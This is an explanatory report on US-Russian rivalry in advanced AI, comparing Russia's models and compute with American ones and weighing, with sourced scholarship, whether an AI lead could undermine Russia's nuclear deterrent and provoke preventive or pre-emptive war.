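# US-Russian competition over advanced AI and the risk of hasty action in a crisis

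## The United States and Russia in advanced AI

The United States is far ahead of Russia in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems and own most of the chips that run them. Russian companies build their own language models, largely on American chips they bought before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the two countries are peers in nuclear weapons, and each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

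That combination worries people who study nuclear risk. A government that expected to lose the AI competition permanently might try to steal, sabotage or destroy its rival's systems, and in this case the rival has thousands of nuclear warheads. The attempt would be most dangerous during some other crisis, when leaders have little time and poor information. Most published analysis of the problem is about the United States and China. China has a large AI industry and designs its own advanced chips. Russia has neither on a comparable scale, so conclusions about China may not apply to it.

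### Five terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and plan a series of tasks, unlike a program that only recognises faces. A model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, which is one reason they disagree widely about when it will arrive.

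Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Arguments that one country could gain a lead no other could counter usually assume AI of this kind. Since September 2026 the word has also had a looser use. According to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), President Trump announced before the UN General Assembly that Washington would start using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal. In this sense the term covers all AI, so a US official who speaks of "super intelligence" may mean today's chatbots and data centres, and readers have to judge the meaning from context.

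Developers need compute, meaning chips and processing time, both to train an AI model and to run it each time somebody uses it. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, uses the same servers for both. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) cites Valery Stromov, who runs the company's Alisa assistant, as saying that traffic at night is about a tenth of the daytime peak, so an automatic system switches the idle servers to training until morning.

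A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training, which finds those numbers, is slow and expensive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, though they still need chips to run it.

Engineers call the individual numbers in a model parameters, and Russian law now uses a count of them as a threshold. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), an act that Putin signed in July 2026 defines a "large fundamental model" as one that has at least a billion parameters and performs a large number of intellectual tasks at a human level. The human-level requirement sounds like AGI, but the parameter threshold shows that the drafters had something more modest in mind, since a model with a billion parameters can run on a phone.

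### How far behind Russia is

Russia's two best-known model families are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT. Regnum's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России* notes that Russia is one of the few states with its own models, while most use foreign ones. The American competitors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other companies.

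Russian estimates of the gap between the two groups are about a year or less. Sberbank has put its own lag at up to nine months. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in Putin's executive office, gave a range of about six to twelve months and claimed that Russia is a leader in AI "alongside the USA and China". Both sources have a stake in how Russian AI is perceived. Sberbank sells GigaChat, and Oreshkin was speaking to a Russia-Africa media forum, where he also praised Russian models for their grasp of local culture and languages.

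A lag measured in months also depends heavily on which task and which rival model are chosen for the comparison. A Russian model might match last year's leading American model at answering questions in Russian but be much further behind at programming unsupervised for hours. If progress at the frontier speeds up, a constant lag of nine months means a growing difference in ability. A follower can also keep the lag short by copying published methods or building on model weights that foreign developers have publicly released, without ever acquiring the means to lead.

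Hardware provides an outside check, through the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Yandex's best supercomputer, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in November 2021, a result Yandex announced itself, and 101st in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). Press reports cite both ranks, and each is correct for its date. The machine scored 21.53 petaflops both times (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), but fell in the ranking because other owners installed faster machines. Yandex's two smaller systems fell in the same way, according to figures from CNews.

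| Yandex supercomputer | Petaflops | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 21.53 | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | 16.02 | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | 12.81 | 40 | 161 |

The current edition of the TOP500 came out in November 2026. A machine now needs 22.74 petaflops to rank in the top hundred, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), so Chervonenkis remains outside it.

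On the June list, the machine directly below it belongs to Bank of America. Four Russian machines rank between 101st and 200th: Yandex's three and Sberbank's Christofari Neo, at 167th. All four use the Nvidia A100, which went on sale in 2020. Kazakhstan's two systems, at 104th and 122nd, use Nvidia's H200, a chip about four years newer.

The Top500 supercomputer ranking is only a rough guide to AI computing power, and it overstates Russia's position. It ranks machines by a test of the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. China's LineShine, ranked first since June, has no graphics chips, according to CNews' *Санкции совершенно по боку. Китай возглавил мировой рейтинг суперкомпьютеров* (2026). Many of the largest American AI clusters are not on the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength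 of the Top500* (2026) quotes a statement in which the list's compilers note that five US cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, much of it in "AI factories" that the companies built for volume.

ITPro also cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres. Epoch measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The two largest sites it tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, have a combined capacity of about 2.12 million H100-equivalents.

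Chervonenkis has 1,592 A100s, according to the specification in ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis*. An H100 does roughly three times the AI training work of an A100, so Chervonenkis is equivalent to about 500 H100s. If the other three Russian machines have chips in proportion to their Top500 scores, the four together hold about 4,600 A100s, equivalent to some 1,500 H100s. On that estimate, the two American sites have around 1,400 times as much AI training capacity. A training run that took the American sites one day would take the four Russian machines nearly four years, even if everything ran perfectly.

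That ratio is rough, because Russian companies, like American ones, have no duty to submit their clusters to a ranking, and some chips reach Russia through third countries. But even if the true Russian total were ten times what the four machines hold, two American sites would still have about 140 times as much, and Epoch tracks 96 sites. The Russian figure may also be too high for late 2026. After drone strikes on its data centres in October, Yandex said that its three supercomputers had survived and that it was moving them to new premises, but it gave no date for switching them back on.

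The officials' figure of nine months and the thousandfold gap in compute can both be true, because the nine months describes how quickly Russian developers reproduce what others have done. The compute gap affects whether they could reach AGI or superintelligence first, which looks very unlikely with their present hardware.

### Why the gap persists

Yandex put its three machines into service in 2021, so their chips predate the tighter sanctions that Western governments imposed after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to Mint, which draws on New York Times reporting, Russian developers still depend on American and Chinese hardware, which sanctions have made harder and more expensive to get. Mint adds that many technology workers have left the country since the war began, though it gives no figure, and that military spending has diverted money from other sectors. Security officials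 monitor domestic models for compliance with censorship rules.

China is the obvious alternative supplier. Mint reports unease in Russia about relying too heavily on Chinese technology, even as the two governments grow closer. That unease is understandable, given that Russia's Western suppliers left within months.

Russian officials prefer to talk about energy. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for investment, claimed on social media in November 2026 that Russia has the world's cheapest and most abundant energy for AI, and added, "Bottleneck solved." Putin made the case more carefully in a speech that week. According to RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026), he called nuclear power stations, large and small, Russia's strongest competitive advantage and proposed public-private partnerships to pay for the investment.

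Power is a constraint for American companies that want to connect millions of chips, but it seems very unlikely to be the main one in Russia. Chervonenkis draws 583 kilowatts, so one 1,000-megawatt reactor could supply about 1,700 copies of it. Russia lacks the chips to build them. Dmitriev may have recognised this, since he also said that Chinese "and even American colleagues" were interested in joint data-centre projects. His statement is the only evidence of American interest, and sanctions would have to change before much came of it.

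### What Russian and American leaders say

In 2017, Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever became the leader in AI would be the ruler of the world. Writers on AI and security have quoted the remark ever since as proof that Moscow sees the technology as a contest for supremacy. Putin was still describing AI as a rivalry in November 2025, when he said that "entire leading countries" were competing for their own language models, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*.

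On 26 November 2026, at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference in Moscow, Putin recalled his 2017 remark and said that the situation had changed dramatically. He said that merely possessing the latest generation of AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable long-term development", according to the English version published by Pravda.ru (2026), and that a country also has to rebuild its management, industry and social services around cooperation between people and autonomous systems. He proposed updating Russia's national AI strategy, which runs to 2036, along those lines.

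Putin's conference address may signal a retreat from the idea of a race, and a calmer Kremlin would lower the risk of a crisis. The address could also be self-serving. Russia cannot match American spending, which gives its leader good reason to claim that spending does not decide the outcome, and in the same speech Putin conceded that some countries invest far more money. An outsider cannot tell from the speech which reading is right, though both are consistent with a government that no longer expects to come first.

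Putin said Russia must not again end up where "someone presses a button and everything stops working", citing the departure of foreign software suppliers. He thought it no less dangerous that somebody might covertly use a program against its owner, and he warned that a model with foreign values could quietly pass them on to millions of users. He also described a technology that is becoming harder to supervise. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) reports him saying that models that only answered questions a couple of years ago now serve as the "brain" of agents that plan and carry out work. He wanted rules on which actions these agents may never take without a human. These fears are about relying on suppliers Russia distrusts. The published accounts of the speech do not mention an American superintelligence that could disarm Russia,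 although much of the strategic literature assumes that a lagging power will fear exactly that.

In September 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, wrote on Telegram that the obvious course would be for states to agree on common principles for regulating AI, and that humanity would have a chance of controlling its development only if they did. He expected the attempt to fail because of corporate greed and "insatiable" human passions. Kommersant's *Медведев усомнился в возможности на международном уровне регулировать ИИ* quotes his conclusion that the only thing left is to count on the mercy of the victor.

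Medvedev did not name the victor. He could have meant a state, a company or the AI itself, and the sentence is bleak in each case. It is unclear how much weight the post deserves, because he has a long record of lurid statements and admits that people criticise him for it. The post shows that a member of the Russian leadership can describe AI as a contest that leaves everyone else at the single winner's disposal, but not that the General Staff plans on that basis. Russia has also not behaved as if agreement were hopeless, since it joined a new Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation in July.

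The third statement came from the Foreign Ministry. In October 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov told Sputnik, a state news outlet, that the American switch to "super intelligence" was cause for concern. He said the phrase departed from the principle that humans keep control of significant decisions. He also saw it as part of a wider strategy to strengthen US technological dominance or, in words he attributed to Trump, to "win the AI race". He said that strategy concentrates technology in a few states and corporations and makes unilateral sanctions routine. Russian officials are not consistent about the vocabulary, however, and six weeks later Dmitriev was advertising Russian energy to the world "for SI".

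The United States has openly stated the aim that Alimov attributes to it. In July 2025, the White House published its national AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Washington sees China as its main competitor, and American officials rarely mention Russia as a contender. Russian leaders are therefore bystanders to a race whose stated purpose is dominance, even though they would have to live with the result.

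### The nuclear balance

Russia is a peer of the United States in nuclear weapons. In recent years the Federation of American Scientists has estimated from open sources that each country has somewhat more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantling. Together they own well over four-fifths of the world's total. Each keeps its weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers so that no single attack could destroy them all.

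Until this year, the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (long-range weapons ready for use) on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but promised to keep to the limits.

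New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement now limits the US and Russian arsenals. Digi24 reported in April that the Trump administration had declined to extend the treaty. Thomas DeNanno of the State Department said the treaty placed unacceptable one-sided restrictions on the United States and had permitted the deployment of more shorter-range weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a two-country system had lost its relevance as China's arsenal grew, and promised to modernise American forces and negotiate from strength. Gennady Gatilov, Moscow's envoy in Geneva, also wanted more countries included, but named Britain and France.

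It is unclear whether the old limits still hold. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would keep to them if the United States did the same. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported an understanding that both sides would observe the treaty's terms for six months after it lapsed. If that report was right, the understanding ran out in early August 2026 unless the governments renewed it. Neither side could quickly put thousands more warheads on its missiles, but both have warheads in storage and room on existing missiles for some of them. With no inspections, each has to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find out whether the other has begun adding warheads.

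Digi24 reported that Medvedev told an audience that month that a nuclear apocalypse was "truly possible" and that anyone who failed to see this was a dreamer or a fool. He said that he did not want one, and that Russia keeps its nuclear forces because it cannot rule one out. He routinely speaks in this tone. His reasoning is standard Russian policy, and it explains why weakness in AI has different consequences for Russia than for a middling power without nuclear weapons.

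China can hope to answer an American lead in AI with its own chips and models, but Russia, with only a few thousand ageing processors on the public record, cannot expect to. It relies instead on its nuclear arsenal to deter stronger rivals, whether their advantage is in AI or in another field. An American lead in AI would become an emergency for Moscow only if someone there came to believe that AI could make the arsenal useless as a deterrent.

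## Could a lead in AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Russia's arsenal deters the United States because Russia could still retaliate with part of it after an American first strike. This second-strike capability depends on how many weapons would survive and still work, so a country with a few hundred well-hidden warheads may be safer than one with thousands in known places.

AI could defeat Russia's nuclear deterrent only if it brought the United States close to being able to launch a "splendid first strike." Nuclear strategists use this term for a counterforce attack that leaves the victim with nothing to retaliate with. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces and their command, not its cities.

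### What would count as a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that the leader could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. An economic or conventional military lead is not enough, since the United States already has both over Russia. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace make this point in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Bulgarian outlet Fakti reposted as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited influence over the Kremlin, which they attribute largely to Russia's nuclear weapons.

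The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting states from invasion even if AI gives one side a vastly larger economy and swarms of excellent drones. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its economy. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion.

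In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear powers depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on a balance of power. A state that cares enough about the outcome can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. Such threats protect Russia best when its territory or the survival of its government is at stake. They are harder to believe on smaller matters, so Russia could lose allies, markets or a conventional battle to an American lead in AI while its deterrent remained intact.

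*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Under its demanding test, the leading state must be able to disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Disarming Russia alone would not meet that test, because China would still have its weapons.

Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s and assumes AI that can do most office work and programming, though not necessarily superintelligence. He asks whether a disarming strike would be technically feasible and leaves aside whether any government would order one. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt it, and he treats Russia only as a target because, he says, it lacks a domestic AI industry. Sberbank and Yandex build their own models, so this overstates Russia's weakness, but the gap in compute supports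 his choice.

### How many warheads would survive

Suppose that Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads, the old New START ceiling. This figure is not an estimate of its current force.

| Share destroyed | Warheads surviving, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 155 | effectively zero |
| 99% | 16 | about 1 in 6 million |
| 99.9% | 2 | about 1 in 5 |

The last column assumes that each of the 1,550 warheads survives or is destroyed independently of the others. The chance that none survives is then the chance of destroying one warhead, raised to the power of 1,550. To be 90% sure of destroying them all, an attacker would need about a 99.993% chance of destroying each one, which means missing only one in roughly 15,000.

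Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether an attacker must destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons to defeat its deterrent. Most academics hold that the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters, because even a tenth of the Russian arsenal would devastate the United States. The US government has long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is vastly different from losing twenty. Supporters also argue that American threats become more credible if Russia believes Washington can limit the damage.

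Suppose AI let an attacker destroy 95% of an adversary's nuclear weapons instead of 80%. The academic view holds that this would change almost nothing, while the damage-limitation view holds that it could matter a great deal in a confrontation. Calculation can't settle how much damage a president would accept. But the leaders ordering the attack would know what one warhead does to a city, and they would be relying on an untested estimate.

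A counterforce attack also uses up the attacker's own weapons. Pimpale cites a 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who counted 799 points that the United States would need to hit in Russia and calculated that hitting them would take 2,890 warheads. That is almost twice what New START allowed either country to deploy, and the calculation assumes that Russia is at low alert. More accurate missiles would reduce the number of warheads needed, which is one reason Pimpale expects AI-assisted weapons research to matter.

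### Mobile missiles

Russia carries some of its long-range missiles on large trucks. The trucks can hide under nets or bridges, or in tunnels, and they move often. Missiles in silos are easier to attack because the silos cannot move.

AI could help with the search. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and Winter-Levy considers machine learning well suited to picking out launchers from them. Even an approximate location would help, because in most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be. A smaller area would take fewer warheads per truck.

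But the defender has cheap ways to enlarge the area again. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list nets over roads, decoy vehicles, fewer radio transmissions and faster driving. Russia could also jam or attack satellites, or feed false information into channels that American intelligence monitors. Most of this needs no advanced AI, so Russia's weakness in computing matters less than it would in a contest to build the best model. The attacker still has to find every launcher and destroy them all within minutes or hours, in coordination with attacks on all other targets.

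Pimpale answers much of this by pointing out that Russia keeps its mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attack without warning could hit them at known locations. An attacker would need to track them only after Russia had raised its alert level and sent them out. Even then, he thinks satellites and AI could locate most of them, though Russia could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Locating most of them would still fall far short of the percentages in the table.

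If he is right, a disarming attack is easiest in quiet times, when Washington has the least reason to consider one, and harder once a crisis has begun. Russia can protect itself by dispersing its launchers early, but American satellites would detect the movement, and dispersal can look like preparation for war.

### Submarines

A submarine carrying nuclear missiles can stay submerged for months. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Nuclear submarines have sometimes collided without hearing each other first.

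The argument for AI is that it could combine many weak signals that mean little separately. Winter-Levy mentions sonar, the small disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and faint surface wakes that a radar satellite might pick up. Underwater drones could add more readings. There is also a precedent in the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, which was more successful than people generally acknowledge. Those submarines were easier to follow because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

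Physics limits how well AI could help track submarines today. Submarines are getting harder to hear because they are becoming quieter while commercial shipping makes the oceans louder. Watching even part of an ocean continuously would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance. Russia can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and it operates its real submarines close to home, where its own sensors and ships can protect them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next 20 years.

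These conclusions apply to Russia with some adjustment. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Russia keeps a much smaller share of its warheads at sea than the United States does, so it depends more on missiles carried by trucks or kept in silos. Pimpale adds that in peacetime only a handful of submarines would be at sea, and the rest would be in known ports.

A handful of surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, while outside analysts usually estimate that the newest Russian boats can carry up to about 100. If an attacker destroyed everything except one of those boats, it would eliminate about 94% of an illustrative arsenal of 1,550 warheads but still face the remaining 100.

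### Missile defence

An attacker with good enough missile defences would not need a perfect first strike. Pimpale thinks missile defence is what would make such an attack viable, but he calls present defences grossly inadequate because the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target.

How well the defence works depends heavily on how many warheads survive. Against 155 surviving warheads, 44 interceptors would stop about 24, and 131 would get through. Against 16, the defender could fire two or three interceptors at each warhead, and about two would get through. Against two warheads, with 22 interceptors for each, almost nothing would get through. These estimates favour the defence because they assume that every interceptor can reach every warhead and that the interceptors fail independently.

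It also ignores decoys. If each of the 16 warheads travelled with nine decoys that radar could not distinguish from it, the defence would face 160 objects. It would hit about 24 of them, only two or three of which would be warheads. About 14 warheads would reach their targets.

AI might help tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths, and design lighter interceptors. Pimpale sees the most promise in lower prices, and thinks AI-assisted research could make interceptors cheap enough for a superpower to afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

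Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Software that recognises Russian decoys has to learn from data about them, which Russia has good reason to hide or falsify during its missile tests. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch and destroy warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Extra decoys also usually cost much less than extra interceptors. As an example of today's costs, Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

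Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a state facing an impenetrable missile defence might, like a drug trafficker, smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, which would restore deterrence in a particularly frightening form.

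### Command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack and carry launch orders. If an attacker could disable Russia's NC3, Russia might be unable to launch its surviving warheads.

This changes the calculation, because the table assumes independent failures. Suppose an attack destroys 99% of the warheads and also has a one-in-ten chance of cutting every surviving crew off from its orders. The average number of warheads Russia can fire falls only from 16 to 14, but the chance of no retaliation at all rises from about one in six million to about one in ten. Attacking would still be a terrible bet, with a nine-in-ten chance of retaliation, but the chance of success would no longer be negligible.

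Pimpale thinks AI would have its most direct effect through cyberattacks, since breaking into computer networks depends almost entirely on software and intelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that AI-assisted cyberattacks might disable early warning or interrupt orders, and that the danger could grow as states replace old analogue equipment with digital systems. Leaders could have too little time to respond even without a cyberattack. Pimpale estimates that missiles launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and that leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

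Russia's nuclear command system is well defended. Russia has command bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock that would probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. It also has airborne command posts and separate communication networks. An intruder would need continuous access to those networks, and if Russia discovered the intrusion, it could raise its alert level or even conclude that an attack had begun. Winter-Levy also points out that nobody can rehearse such an operation on the real target. The attacker would have to build a model of a secret Russian system and hope that it was accurate.

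The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy says it would trigger retaliation automatically, while Pimpale says it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, who could then decide whether to launch. Pimpale's version seems better supported, because he cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners briefly considered full automation but rejected it as too likely to start a war by accident. On either account, killing Russia's leaders would not reliably prevent a response.

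Russia might also fire before the attack arrived. A policy Putin announced in 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing its border. Pimpale doubts that outsiders can know whether Russia would launch on a warning. Overall, he judges that a disarming strike would require disrupting the response, but that this would be far from sufficient, since the attacker would still have to find the surviving weapons and intercept whatever they fired.

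### Could AI outrun the countermeasures?

Pimpale accepts that deterrence has lasted because it is difficult to break, and that Russia would respond to each American advance. But he argues that with much better AI, the United States could counter those responses faster than Russia could produce new ones. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the capability.

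Fearon gives several reasons why the side that invents faster might not win. A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, supply chains and trained crews, and an armed service then has to make thousands of decisions about how to use the weapon. People and departments disagree over those decisions, and no amount of intelligence removes the disagreement. Randomness also helps the defender. If a Russian commander tossed a coin to choose a launcher's next hiding place, an AI could not predict the result without physical information it does not have.

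Fearon's strongest argument is that a disarming strike could not be tested under real conditions. Engineers make complicated systems reliable by running them many times and correcting what goes wrong. The strike would happen once, against an opponent trying to spoil it, and a very large number of steps would have to work the first time. AI could improve simulations of the strike, but nobody would know whether they were right.

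Edward Geist of the research institute RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligence. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises another of Geist's ideas, that AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side. AI could generate convincing decoys and false signals, acting as a "fog of war machine".

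Like the sceptics, Pimpale expects physical experiments to limit how much AI can speed up research. The United States might improve its software for analysing satellite images without Russia noticing, but his plan also needs a hundred thousand interceptors in orbit, which would be hard to miss. He thinks an attacker might disguise some preparations, but that espionage could expose them. The capabilities that the United States could most easily hide are therefore not enough for a disarming strike. Adding the interceptors might make them enough, but would probably give Russia years of notice.

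Advance warning helps Russia only if it acts on it. Winter-Levy notes that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, which gave the US Navy its advantage for a time. Today's Russia has a war to pay for and a small technology sector. But it starts with a much larger arsenal than China's, which the Pentagon put at about 600 warheads in 2025, and many of the countermeasures are cheap.

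On this evidence, a disarming American strike on Russia is very unlikely with present technology or steady progress from it. This is less certain if AI begins to automate its own development and goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say this could change their conclusion. Even then, military organisations would probably adopt the new systems more slowly than laboratories produced them, and a president would have to risk American cities by trusting an AI system to have found all of Russia's nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

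### An advantage that Russia only fears

Russia could act on a mistaken belief about American capabilities. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. If Moscow believed it was about to lose its deterrent, it might consider attacking while it still had one.

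Such a fear would be hard to dispel. Russian intelligence can count American submarines more easily than it can measure how well American software searches satellite images. Washington could not prove that it lacked the ability to find Russian launchers without revealing what it can do, and Moscow would have little reason to believe a denial. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general John Shanahan writes that reliable detection of submarines could also erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

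Sensible precautions would then create new dangers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a worried state to build more warheads, move its launchers faster and let lower-ranking officers fire without waiting for orders. Each step makes a disarming strike harder but an accidental launch more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise describe states moving gradually towards hair-trigger alert because they would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. It would also be dangerous if an American president wrongly believed that the United States could carry out a disarming strike.

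If Russian leaders came to fear a disarming strike, their response might not fit American expectations, because the two countries mean different things by deterrence. Luba Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2025) contrasts Russian doctrine with the Western theory that the prospect of mutual destruction makes rational governments cautious. Russian "strategic deterrence" is continuous in peace and war, combines military and non-military measures, and can include the use of force. Since 2014, Russian doctrine has extended the concept to precision conventional weapons, information operations, cyberspace and outer space.

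Zatsepina argues that this difference makes misreading more likely, especially once each side builds its own assumptions into AI systems that help it make decisions. Her analysis is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. Given the doctrine, Russian officers might regard a limited cyberattack on an American data centre as a warning that strengthens deterrence, while American officers might see it as the first move in a war.

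## Why a state that is falling behind might strike first

A government might attack a stronger rival, even knowing it will suffer, if it thinks waiting would be worse. Political scientists have studied this reasoning for decades, mostly in cases involving armies, territory and atomic bombs. Their models show fairly exactly when a declining state would prefer war.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

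A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel launched one in June 1981, when its aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. The Israeli government feared what Iraq might do years later with plutonium from the reactor, although Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack.

A state attacks pre-emptively because it believes its rival is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. After Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Historians still dispute whether Egypt intended to attack, but Israel justified its strike by the threat of an attack within days, not by how strong Egypt might be in ten years.

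Writers on AI often blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses "preemptive" for an attack on American data centres before a superintelligence is finished. Under the definitions here, that attack would be preventive, because it would target a future capability rather than missiles about to launch.

A state planning a preventive attack can choose the date, so it has months or years to spy, bargain or change its mind, whereas a leader who expects incoming missiles has only minutes to decide whether to strike pre-emptively. But a preventive attack can lead to a pre-emptive one. If Russia sabotaged an American data centre and the United States responded by raising its nuclear alert, Russian leaders who had been worried about their position in the 2030s might start to fear an attack that night.

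### The security dilemma

When a state takes steps to protect itself, it can unintentionally make another state less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). For example, the United States might build data centres to stay ahead of China, and Russia might respond by dispersing its missile launchers for fear that the same computers could speed up American weapons research.

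Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. It is worst when attacking is easier and the preparations look alike. If defending is easier, both states can be reasonably safe even when neither can tell what the other is preparing for. He treated a secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons as equivalent to a strong defence.

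Offensive AI is hard to tell from defensive AI, because the same chips can run a translation service or search satellite images for Russian launchers. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it describes American companies poorly, because they sell access to the same models they are racing to improve.

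Moscow might not treat American AI companies as private. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. They saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Russian officials could easily assume the same, since a state-controlled bank builds one of Russia's two main model families.

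Defence still has the advantage over attack between the United States and Russia, because Russia can hide enough warheads to retaliate. This makes their security dilemma milder, and better information could ease it further. The commitment problem is harder to solve, because it can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts.

### The commitment problem

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things, there should usually be some peaceful bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave three reasons they might fail to reach one: they may bluff about their strength, be unable to divide what they are fighting over, or be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

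Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that conflicts over things that can't be divided are really a problem of mistrust. Two states that want the same holy city could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war and none of the destruction. They don't, because neither trusts the other to leave if it loses.

Mistrust becomes acute when power is shifting. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court will enforce that promise. If the shift is large enough, the rising state will want to break its word, and the declining state can foresee this. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

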